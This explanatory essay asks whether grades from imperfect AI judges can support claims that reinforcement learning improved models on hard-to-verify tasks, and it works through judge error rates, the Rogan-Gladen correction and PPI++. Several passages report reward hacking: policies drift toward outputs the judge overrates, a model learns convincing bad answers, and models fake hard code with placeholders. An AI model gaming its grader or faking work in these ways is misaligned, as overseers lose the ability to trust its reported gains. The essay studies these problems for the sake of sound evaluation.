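# Can hard-to-verify qualities be measured well enough to support claims about models trained with reinforcement learning?

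## What is claimed, and what makes a target hard to verify

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by grading its behaviour and making better-graded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first used it to make answers more helpful and less offensive. They then used it with great success for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. They now also use it for work that no program can fully check, such as medical advice, scientific research and code that other people will have to maintain. When a developer claims that this last kind of training worked, the evidence is grades from tests, AI systems or people, all of which are sometimes wrong. How well these grades support the claim depends on why the work is hard to check and how much the developer is claiming.

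### From a grade to a change in the model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers and a procedure for using them. The procedure takes some text, computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, one question can produce many different answers, and reinforcement learning depends on this variety. The model writes several answers, a grader scores each, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call a copy saved during training a checkpoint.

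The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI gave an unusually full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy wrote sixteen answers. The algorithm then worked out an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the sixteen) ÷ standard deviation of the sixteen rewards

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero, because the policy learns only from differences among its own answers. The rewards don't show why an answer was right, so training reinforces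 whatever set the high-scoring answers apart, whether or not it had anything to do with their being right.

DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each, and the model's average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. People seldom do the grading in this kind of training because there are too many answers. This run produced about 5.3 million, which would take a human grader about 89,000 hours at a minute each.

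### Verifiers, judges and rubrics

The cheapest grader is a verifier, a program that checks an output. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI's program compared the policy's final answer, which had to be in a fixed format, with an answer key. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. Many verifiers are partial, meaning they check only some of what makes an output good. A test suite can show that code returns the right results on the cases it contains, but not whether another programmer will be able to follow the code.

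When a program can't check an output, developers use a judge, a language model that grades it. They can write instructions for an existing model or train a reward model on examples of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, those examples come from people's choices between answers. DeepSeek-AI instead had another language model compare pairs of answers to the same question four times, in shuffled order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The shuffling was a precaution against judges favouring an answer because of its position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites several studies in which single judges favoured answers for their position or length and changed their verdicts between runs.

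A rubric, an idea borrowed from schools, breaks the judge's task into parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics for language models as structured sets of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for turning the answers into a reward, which adds the weights of the desirable features that are present and the undesirable ones that are absent, then divides by the total weight. For example, an invented rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and a penalty of 3 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that only tells the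 user to call an ambulance scores (5 + 0 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.8, and a blank answer scores 0.3 because it avoids the penalty.

A judge has to decide whether each criterion in a rubric is met, so *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says rubric training depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Like many other papers, it uses "verifier" for the language model that applies the rubric. It is better to distinguish verifiers from judges, because a program that runs tests and a model that reads prose fail in different ways.

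### What makes a target fuzzy

A fuzzy target is a quality that is hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear, success is hard to check, or both. For example, "Improve this essay" has an unclear goal. "Write a biography without factual errors" has a clear goal, but checking the result takes a lot of work. "Find a promising line of research" has an unclear goal and results that are hard to check.

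Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes what makes a task easy to verify. Wei considers a task suited to reinforcement learning if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The law is a slogan rather than a measured relationship, but the list is useful because a task can lack only one of these properties, and it matters a great deal which one.

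Some outputs can be verified but are **slow to check**. Someone can look up each of the few dozen factual claims in a biography, but Wei notes that checking an essay's facts may take longer than writing the essay. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short biographies and a second to point out the claim most likely to be false, so that only that claim needed looking up. Compared with checking every claim, this cut the number of checks from about 439,000 to 77,000, with slightly higher factual precision (0.889 against 0.867).

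Other outputs **take a long time to evaluate**. Wei's example is a new diet, such as bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. The same is true of much research, since an idea's value may only become clear from later work.

Creative writing is hard to verify because of its **dependence on taste**. Whether the ending of a story is moving, for example, depends on who reads it. DeepSeek-AI named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes a similar point about readers' preferences in general, which are subjective, unlike the answer to an equation.

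**Dispute among experts** concerns questions that the experts suppose have a right answer, though it can look like a difference of taste. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith considers conceptual work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and observes that the main way to evaluate such work is for people to think about it. Two able researchers may read the same argument and disagree about whether it is decisive or confused, in which case at least one of them is mistaken. Polling researchers doesn't settle whether the argument is sound, whereas polling readers does settle whether they like a story.

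Finally, some work is **easy to fake**. The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which twelve language models tried to reproduce a published experiment, a game where two players argue over the identity of a handwritten digit. Several models filled the hardest parts of the program with placeholders. Later models wrote code that looked mostly right and that a hurried reader would have accepted, but it contained mistakes such as a missing minus sign, which made the players cooperate instead of compete.

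Costly checking differs from the other four cases because a procedure that gives the right answer exists, and the only obstacle is money. A developer who cannot afford to check every biography can fully check a random sample and estimate the rest, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The developer can also compare any cheaper method with the full check to find out how often it is wrong. Slow outcomes are the most similar case, since waiting eventually produces an answer, though perhaps after a newer model has replaced the one under study. In the other three cases, spending more does not buy the right answer. Adding a thousand readers gives a more precise estimate of average taste among such readers, and adding experts gives a more precise picture of how experts divide. A second hurried reader will tend to miss the same faked work that the first one missed.

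This distinction is not always clear. Wu and colleagues point out that a program may have infinitely many possible inputs, so more testing can extend a partial check of the code but never complete it. Real tasks also combine several difficulties. Judging a medical answer takes a physician's time, the patient's recovery comes later, and physicians may disagree about both the answer and the recovery.

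How hard a task is to verify can also depend on the quality of the attempts. In the digit-game test, a correct program must meet fourteen requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass or fail, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts, however, were so poor that a checklist would have shown almost no difference between them, and the task would have looked unverifiable.

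### Four claims

"The training worked" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

1. The trained model scores higher than the original under this judge.
2. The trained model's outputs are better by the standards of experts.
3. Training improved the underlying ability.
4. The improvement carries over to other work.

The ladder has a precedent in educational testing. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) recounts the measurement theorist Michael Kane's view that anyone who uses a test score makes at least three inferences: that the scoring was sound, that the test-taker would score similarly on similar questions, and that the score indicates something beyond the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the same thinking to machine learning. A score alone implies very little, and each broader conclusion requires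 further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

**The first claim** needs only statistical premises to extend beyond the answers already graded. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three: the test questions are independent of the model (for instance, it did not train on them), they are a fair sample of the questions one cares about, and there are enough of them. A developer can usually meet these conditions with a few hundred new questions. The claim will still be true even if the judge is badly wrong about quality.

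The second claim also requires that the judge's grades follow those of experts, and that they do so equally well for both models. This last premise, here called constancy, means that the judge's error rates are the same for every model in the comparison. A judge that wrongly accepts a tenth of bad answers from either model makes the difference between them look smaller. If it accepts a tenth of the original model's bad answers and a third of the trained model's, it can show a difference where none exists. If the judge uses a rubric, the claim also requires that the criteria cover what experts care about.

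**The third claim** requires that the gain did not come from presentation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in which much of the gain did come from presentation. They trained a small model on mathematics and scored it in two ways. The strict score required the right answer inside the prescribed markers, while the lenient score required only the right answer. After a short period of training, the strict score had risen from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while the lenient score had changed much less. Most of the early improvement came from the model putting answers it could already produce into a form the grader could read. Another 2,000 steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, and the lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

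Even without the formatting effect, it is unclear what "ability" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, where the trained model more reliably solves problems the original could solve sometimes, from expansion, where it solves problems the original could not solve in any number of tries. Expansion in this strict sense is almost impossible to demonstrate, because a language model ordinarily gives every text a nonzero probability. In practice, researchers give each model a fixed number of tries and count the problems it solves at least once.

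The results conflict. In a related test, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a model got right only after training and found that the original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised success on a single try by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success within 64 tries from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, which would be a difference of one problem in a set of thirty. By contrast, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with two tries than its original did with sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found trained agents ahead as the number of tries grew, under several training algorithms. The favourable results come from agents that act over many turns, which may partly explain the conflict, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the matter as still debated. Greater reliability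 is enough of an improvement for most users, but a developer who makes the third claim ought to state whether it means greater reliability or the ability to solve new problems.

This kind of test is especially weak for fuzzy targets, because each extra try gives the grader another chance to accept a bad output. If a judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad outputs, and its errors on separate tries are independent, then a model that never produces a good output will still appear to succeed at least once in 64 tries on 96 per cent of problems.

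**The fourth claim** needs evidence that the other work resembles the tested work in the respects that matter. DeepSeek-AI's figures show that this can't be assumed. During the reasoning stage of training, the model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 59 to 74 per cent, while its score on one benchmark of user preferences rose by less than six points and its score on another fell by almost four.

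Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences may each be well supported while the chain joining them is not, typically because the two studies use a phrase such as "legal reasoning" for different things. For example, one study may test a model alone on questions with the relevant text supplied, while another tests finished memos after a lawyer's review. Reynolds adds that if a firm tests a system on its own cases, under its own procedures, the result can be valid without support from the benchmark. Similarly, a direct trial of the other work supports the fourth claim better than careful step-by-step inference from the first.

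### Reliability and validity

Two terms from psychology help sort out what can go wrong. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements, or different graders, agree. *Validity* is how well a score supports the claim someone draws from it. *Position* (2025) uses nearly the same pair for AI evaluation, though it ties validity to the capability a test is meant to measure.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still not valid. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, counted a prediction as correct if the official label was among a program's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a dog sitting in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would be marked correct, even though four of them are absurd. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" are all sensible for that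 picture, but would be marked as an error. The scoring is reliable because it would give the same two results every time, but it is a poor measure of how well a program recognises what is in a picture.

However, a score can be valid for one claim and not for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that ImageNet scores rank programs correctly, even though the error rates do not transfer well to other collections of images, which makes the scores a poor guide to how good any one program is.

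Reliability is easy to establish by running the judge again, but validity takes more work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the usual kinds of evidence for it. For a judge of medical answers, these would require roughly that the criteria cover everything that matters in an answer, that the scores agree with an outside standard such as physicians' grades, and that the scores rise and fall with related measures but not with unrelated ones. A judge whose scores follow word count more closely than accuracy fails the last test, even if it is consistent.

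People usually want to know about something broader than the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of policymakers, who care whether a system can do mathematics and have little interest in any one benchmark.

### Why a trained model is a special case

All this applies to any test. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it has already selected the model for high scores on a measure much like the one used to assess it. A school examiner who overrates long essays introduces some error into every mark, but the problem is worse if the same examiner has spent the previous year rewarding those pupils for length.

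The advantage formula can turn a judge's errors into a training signal. Each grade can be treated as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If sixteen answers are equally good, their grades differ only because of error, but dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the size that real ones would have had, and the algorithm trains on them. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of steps, but an error that always favours the same feature, such as length or a confident tone, gradually pushes the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates. The reward then rises without the achievement it was meant to represent, which is called reward hacking.

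This undermines the constancy that the second claim depends on. If the judge's error rates are measured on the original model's answers, before the policy has adapted to the judge, they may not hold for later answers.

Testing a model with a different judge from the one used in training helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. In the last stage of DeepSeek-AI's training, part of the reward came from a reward model, and the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a version of GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent. A language model using Arena-Hard's prompt format had supplied the preferences used to train that reward model. The two judges were different models, and DeepSeek-AI had balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so much of the gain may well be real. But both judges were language models given nearly the same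 question, so answers that exploited a weakness common to both would also raise the score. DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied this problem by separating the judge that supplied the rewards, called the training judge, from those used only for evaluation. A panel of three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers by the same rubric. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the difference suggests errors by the training judge. Because a flaw in the rubric would mislead both, the researchers also asked judges to compare the answers without a rubric. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, its members scored about 79 to 81 against human graders.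 Human graders agree with one another roughly as well, but these scores still leave room for errors that all three models share.

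## What statistical theory allows one to infer from an imperfect judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a correct estimate of how often a model succeeds, if we know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms, and much of the theory of AI judges comes from their work. These methods work well for one model at one time, but a claim about training compares two models, so it depends heavily on whether the judge's error rates are the same for both.

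In the simplest case, a judge accepts or rejects each output. People also grade some of the outputs, called the calibration set, and their grades, called gold labels, are treated as correct. This assumes that every output has one right grade, which is doubtful for many fuzzy targets.

### From true success rate to raw score

Three numbers determine how many outputs the judge accepts. The model's true success rate is θ (theta), the judge's sensitivity is q1 and its specificity is q0. The judge can accept an output in two ways. Either the output is good, which has probability θ, and the judge recognises it, which has probability q1. Or the output is bad, which has probability 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly accepts it, which has probability 1 − q0. The expected raw score p is the sum:

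p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

If a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, then out of 100 outputs the judge accepts 36 of the 40 good ones and 12 of the 60 bad ones. The raw score is 48 per cent, which is eight percentage points too high.

The same equation can be written in terms of Youden's J, which is q1 + q0 − 1:

p = J·θ + (1 − q0)

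The raw score is a straight-line function of the true success rate. A model that never succeeds still scores 1 − q0, and each point of real improvement adds J points to the raw score. The judge in the example has a J of 0.7, so a real gain of ten points raises the raw score by seven. If J is zero, the line is flat and the raw score contains no information about the model's true success rate.

An imperfect judge can overestimate or underestimate a model's success rate, depending on how good the model is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90 per cent of good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones (its specificity). This judge overestimates any true success rate below 75 per cent, because weak models produce many bad outputs, and the ones it wrongly accepts outnumber the good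 outputs it wrongly rejects. Above 75 per cent, the reverse happens and the judge underestimates the rate.

If constancy holds, so that the judge has the same q1 and q0 for two models, the term 1 − q0 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the difference in raw scores is J times the true difference. It is too small, but it has the right sign as long as J is positive. Epidemiologists call errors that occur at the same rates in both groups non-differential misclassification. When the rates differ, the misclassification is differential, and the measured difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

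### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Applied to the example, the correction gives (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.40, the true success rate.

In practice nobody knows q1 and q0 exactly, and developers estimate them from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. It is built on the following variance, where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set:

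variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] ÷ J²

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the raw score, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. They tested the interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, and it contained the true success rate about 95 per cent of the time. An interval drawn around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the success rates at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

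The variance is divided by J², so the width of the interval grows as 1/J. J is the slope of the line relating the raw score to true success. If J is 0.1, a ten-point difference in true success moves the raw score by only one point, so the correction has to multiply that difference by ten, which also multiplies the sampling noise by ten. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first of the three variance terms, because the other two depend on human labels.

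A developer with human labels could instead ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled outputs are good. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than this, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge must be right at least 85 per cent of the time on both good and bad outputs (a J of about 0.71), and even then the correction is more precise only when the true success rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough. One judge was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has a similar result for deciding whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low. A test based on corrected judge scores outperforms one based on human labels alone only if the judge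 has high sensitivity and rarely accepts bad outputs.

### A gain that did not happen

Now suppose that a developer trains the model, and that the true success rate stays at 0.40 and the judge's sensitivity at 0.90. But the model has learned to write more convincing bad answers, so the judge's specificity on its outputs falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The new raw score is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60, an increase of 12 points with no change in the true success rate.

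A developer might apply the Rogan-Gladen correction using the error rates measured before training. This gives (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70, or 0.57, so the false gain grows from 12 points to 17. With the error rates after training, the correction gives (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.50, or 0.40, which is the true value.

It may seem odd that a correction should make things worse. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a general account. Let δ (delta) be the part of the change in raw score that comes from changed error rates:

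δ = θ after training × change in sensitivity + (1 − θ after training) × change in false acceptance

In the example, δ is 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12, and accounts for the whole apparent gain. The raw difference between two models shrinks the true difference and includes δ. Correcting with the old error rates means dividing by the old J, which undoes the shrinkage but also enlarges δ, here to 0.12 ÷ 0.70, or 0.17. The correction may be worth it when the models differ a lot, but when they are close there is little shrinkage to undo and it mostly enlarges the error.

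The changed error rates could also hide a large decline in the true success rate. With a specificity of 0.60 after training, that rate could have fallen from 40 to 16 per cent while the raw score stayed at 0.48.

A judge's specificity can change even if the judge is frozen, because specificity is an average over the bad outputs that a particular model produces, and training changes which ones it produces. Suppose a judge rejects 95 per cent of obviously bad answers and 45 per cent of plausible bad ones. If 70 per cent of the original model's bad answers are obvious, the specificity is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 0.80. If training reduces the obvious share to 30 per cent, the specificity falls to 0.60, even though the judge still rejects each kind of answer at the same rate. Some teams monitor a judge by periodically having it regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. Li points out that this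 can detect a change in the judge, but not errors caused by a new model's outputs, because those outputs are not in the set.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the labels avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled sample with a large number of machine predictions, here the judge's grades. To estimate a success rate, the method measures how far the judge's average exceeds the people's average on the labelled outputs, and subtracts that excess from the raw score. In a random sample of the trained model's outputs, the judge would accept about 60 per cent and people about 40 per cent. Subtracting the excess of 20 points from the raw score of 60 per cent gives an estimate of 40 per cent.

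*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this method remains valid however bad the judge is, although poor predictions don't improve precision. The judge's grades do have to be independent of the labelled data, so a developer who has rewritten the judge's instructions until it agreed with the calibration set needs new labels to correct its grades.

The original method could still be less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ (lambda):

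estimate = average gold label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

The estimate starts from what people found in the labelled sample. If the judge scores the unlabelled outputs higher than the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably slightly worse than typical, so the estimate moves up. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance. When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the best value is about J·θ(1 − θ) ÷ p(1 − p), which goes to zero as J does. A useless judge therefore has no effect on the estimate, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

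*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for yes-or-no grades. In large samples, even the original prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate directly how often the model succeeds.

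PPI++ requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs under study, so each model needs its own labels. With Rogan-Gladen, a developer can deliberately collect equal numbers of good and bad outputs, or use another model's outputs if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

The table applies these methods to the false gain. It assumes that the two versions of the model answer different random questions and that the judge assesses 1,000 outputs from each version. If a method uses labels from a version, the table assumes 200 labelled outputs from that version. The margins follow from the variance formulas.

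| Method | Human labels | Estimated gain (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0 | +12 | ±4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old error rates for both versions | 200 | +17 | ±7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 400 | 0 | ±16 |
| Gold labels alone | 400 | 0 | ±10 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 400 | 0 | ±8 |

The two wrong estimates have the narrowest margins of error. A confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but not an error that would recur in every sample. A developer who looked only at the intervals would therefore prefer the methods that reported a gain where there was none. Adding the judge to the same 400 labels narrows the margin modestly, from ten points to eight.

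### Sharing one calibration set between two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when developers label one model's outputs and reuse the judge's error rates for every later model. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if it uses the same shared calibration set. Its estimate is right for a new model only if λ equals 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction. Any method that uses shared labels to recover a true difference from the judge's scores has to divide by J, so it also divides any mismatch in error rates by J.

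Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first is J itself, since a low J makes every corrected estimate imprecise and possibly unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two models, reported with a confidence interval. If ΔJ is far from zero, the two models should not share a calibration set. Measuring ΔJ requires some labels from both models, so sharing a calibration set saves less labeling than it would without this check.

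In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly five points better than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 for both models, raw scores already gave a biased comparison. The shared correction became steadily more biased as ΔJ grew. At a ΔJ of 0.3, it was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. For judges of moderate quality, even a ΔJ of 0.05 made its intervals too narrow. PPI++ with separate labels remained comparatively stable.

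The simulations were designed to match the methods' assumptions, so real data are a harder test. Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma as a challenger without any. The results below are for one of the two judges, Mistral Large, and show Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

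| Method | Mathematics (truth: +0.3) | Biology (truth: +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology Gemma was the better model, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put it well behind Qwen and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. This happened because Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. When the correction applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma's raw score of 70 per cent, it estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24 per cent, although the true figure was 77 per cent. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, led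 to the same mistake (−11.5 points raw and −21.8 corrected).

In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler interprets this as evidence that no method is fully reliable when the judge is very poor. Chance may also have contributed, because with a J as low as Gemma's 0.09, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and both judges' results depend on the same random sample of them.

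In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which was clear evidence against sharing labels. In mathematics it was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero. A developer could have concluded from the mathematics result that labels could be shared, and would then have confidently reported a nine-point difference between two models that were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

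Fiedler's formula for the bias also implies that ΔJ can be zero even when changes in the judge's errors bias the comparison. Suppose training makes the judge more lenient towards everything the model writes, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70. J is 0.70 both times, so ΔJ is zero. But if the true success rate stays at 0.40, the raw score rises from 0.48 to 0.58, and correcting both scores with the old error rates produces a false gain of about 14 points. We would expect this general leniency if the model has learned a tone the judge likes. Developers therefore need to report the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as ΔJ.

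Fiedler's two models come from different companies, but Li's study suggests that a judge's error rates can also differ between successive versions of one system. In the study, 35 publicly submitted coding agents, built on the same software but mostly running different language models, tried to fix 250 real faults in software projects. Three judges read the proposed fixes, and the projects' own tests supplied the reference grades. Across 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the scores with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The judges typically accepted 40 to 66 per cent of failed fixes, which puts J at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction multiplied any mismatch in error rates by about two and a half to five.

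Some of that increase could be noise, since dividing by a small J inflates sampling error even when the judge's error rates stay constant. Li checked for this with a different dataset, in which experts had graded the work of four web agents. Using old error rates raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, a larger relative increase than in any simulation where the judge's error rates did not depend on the agent. Li also measured how much a judge helps when both versions have labels. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval for the difference by 13 per cent for the web agents and 5 per cent for the coding agents. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so most of what the judge can detect is common to both and cancels out when they are compared.

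High overall accuracy does not ensure that a judge measures differences correctly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic grader that looked for unsupported claims in answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. It compared prompts rather than models, but the same arithmetic applies. The grader scored 0.916 on F1, a common accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Yet its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 per cent (1 case in 38) to 33.3 per cent (7 in 21) depending on the prompt, though a formal test could not rule out equal rates. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, on which the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the grader but 2.3 according to the language model used as the reference.

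### When old error rates carry over

Lee and colleagues state that their correction stays unbiased when the outputs under test differ from those in the calibration set, but that prediction-powered inference does not. Their claim and Fiedler's are both right, although they seem to conflict, because they concern different kinds of change.

Suppose that training raises the true success rate from 0.40 to 0.60, while the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80. The new raw score is 0.62. Rogan-Gladen with the error rates from before training gives (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60, the true rate. Prediction-powered inference with the labels from before training would subtract the old excess of eight points and give 0.54. This is too low because the judge's average excess depends on the share of outputs that are good, which training has changed. In this case, which Lee and colleagues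 analyse, the old labels can be safely reused only with Rogan-Gladen.

In the earlier example, where the gain was false, prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 0.52 and Rogan-Gladen gives 0.57. Both are wrong, and Rogan-Gladen is further off.

Which of these cases applies depends on whether the judge's error rates stay constant. Lee and colleagues assume that the probability of each verdict, given the true grade, is the same in the calibration set and the test set. The proportion of good outputs can change, but bad outputs must remain as easy to catch on average, and good ones as easy to recognise. They call this assumption mild and realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and instructions. But the example of obvious and plausible errors showed that keeping the judge the same is not enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of responses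 could break the assumption, and it did break for Fiedler's biology questions. It may or may not hold between two ordinary models, and experiments are needed to find out whether reinforcement learning breaks it in practice.

As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for different kinds of output, such as short and long answers. This would work in the invented example, since the judge rejects 95 per cent of obvious errors and 45 per cent of plausible ones both before and after training. But someone has to think of the relevant distinction beforehand and label enough outputs of each kind. If training leads the policy to exploit a weakness nobody thought of, this method will not detect it. Li adds that differences between tasks can also change the judge's overall error rates. If a new version of the model starts solving problems whose solutions are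 harder to recognise, the judge's overall sensitivity falls, even if its error rates on each problem are the same for both versions.

The alternative is to check the assumption. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use one model's labelled outputs to learn how to convert judge scores into expected gold labels. For each further model, they label a small sample and test whether the converted scores are right on average. They tried this on nearly 5,000 user prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the "gold" labels. The conversion passed the test for three other versions of the system but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose gold labels were on average 0.31 lower than predicted. When the test fails, they either relearn the conversion or decline to state how good the model is.

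That policy seems right, though a deliberately unhelpful model is easy to catch. If constancy fails by only a few points, it can produce a false gain of a few points, which may be all a developer claims. A small sample will often miss a failure of that size, so passing the test with one is weak evidence that a small gain is real. Once a developer has labelled enough of the trained model's outputs to test constancy precisely, they can use those labels with PPI++ to estimate the model's success rate directly, without assuming constancy.

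### Ranking models without gold labels

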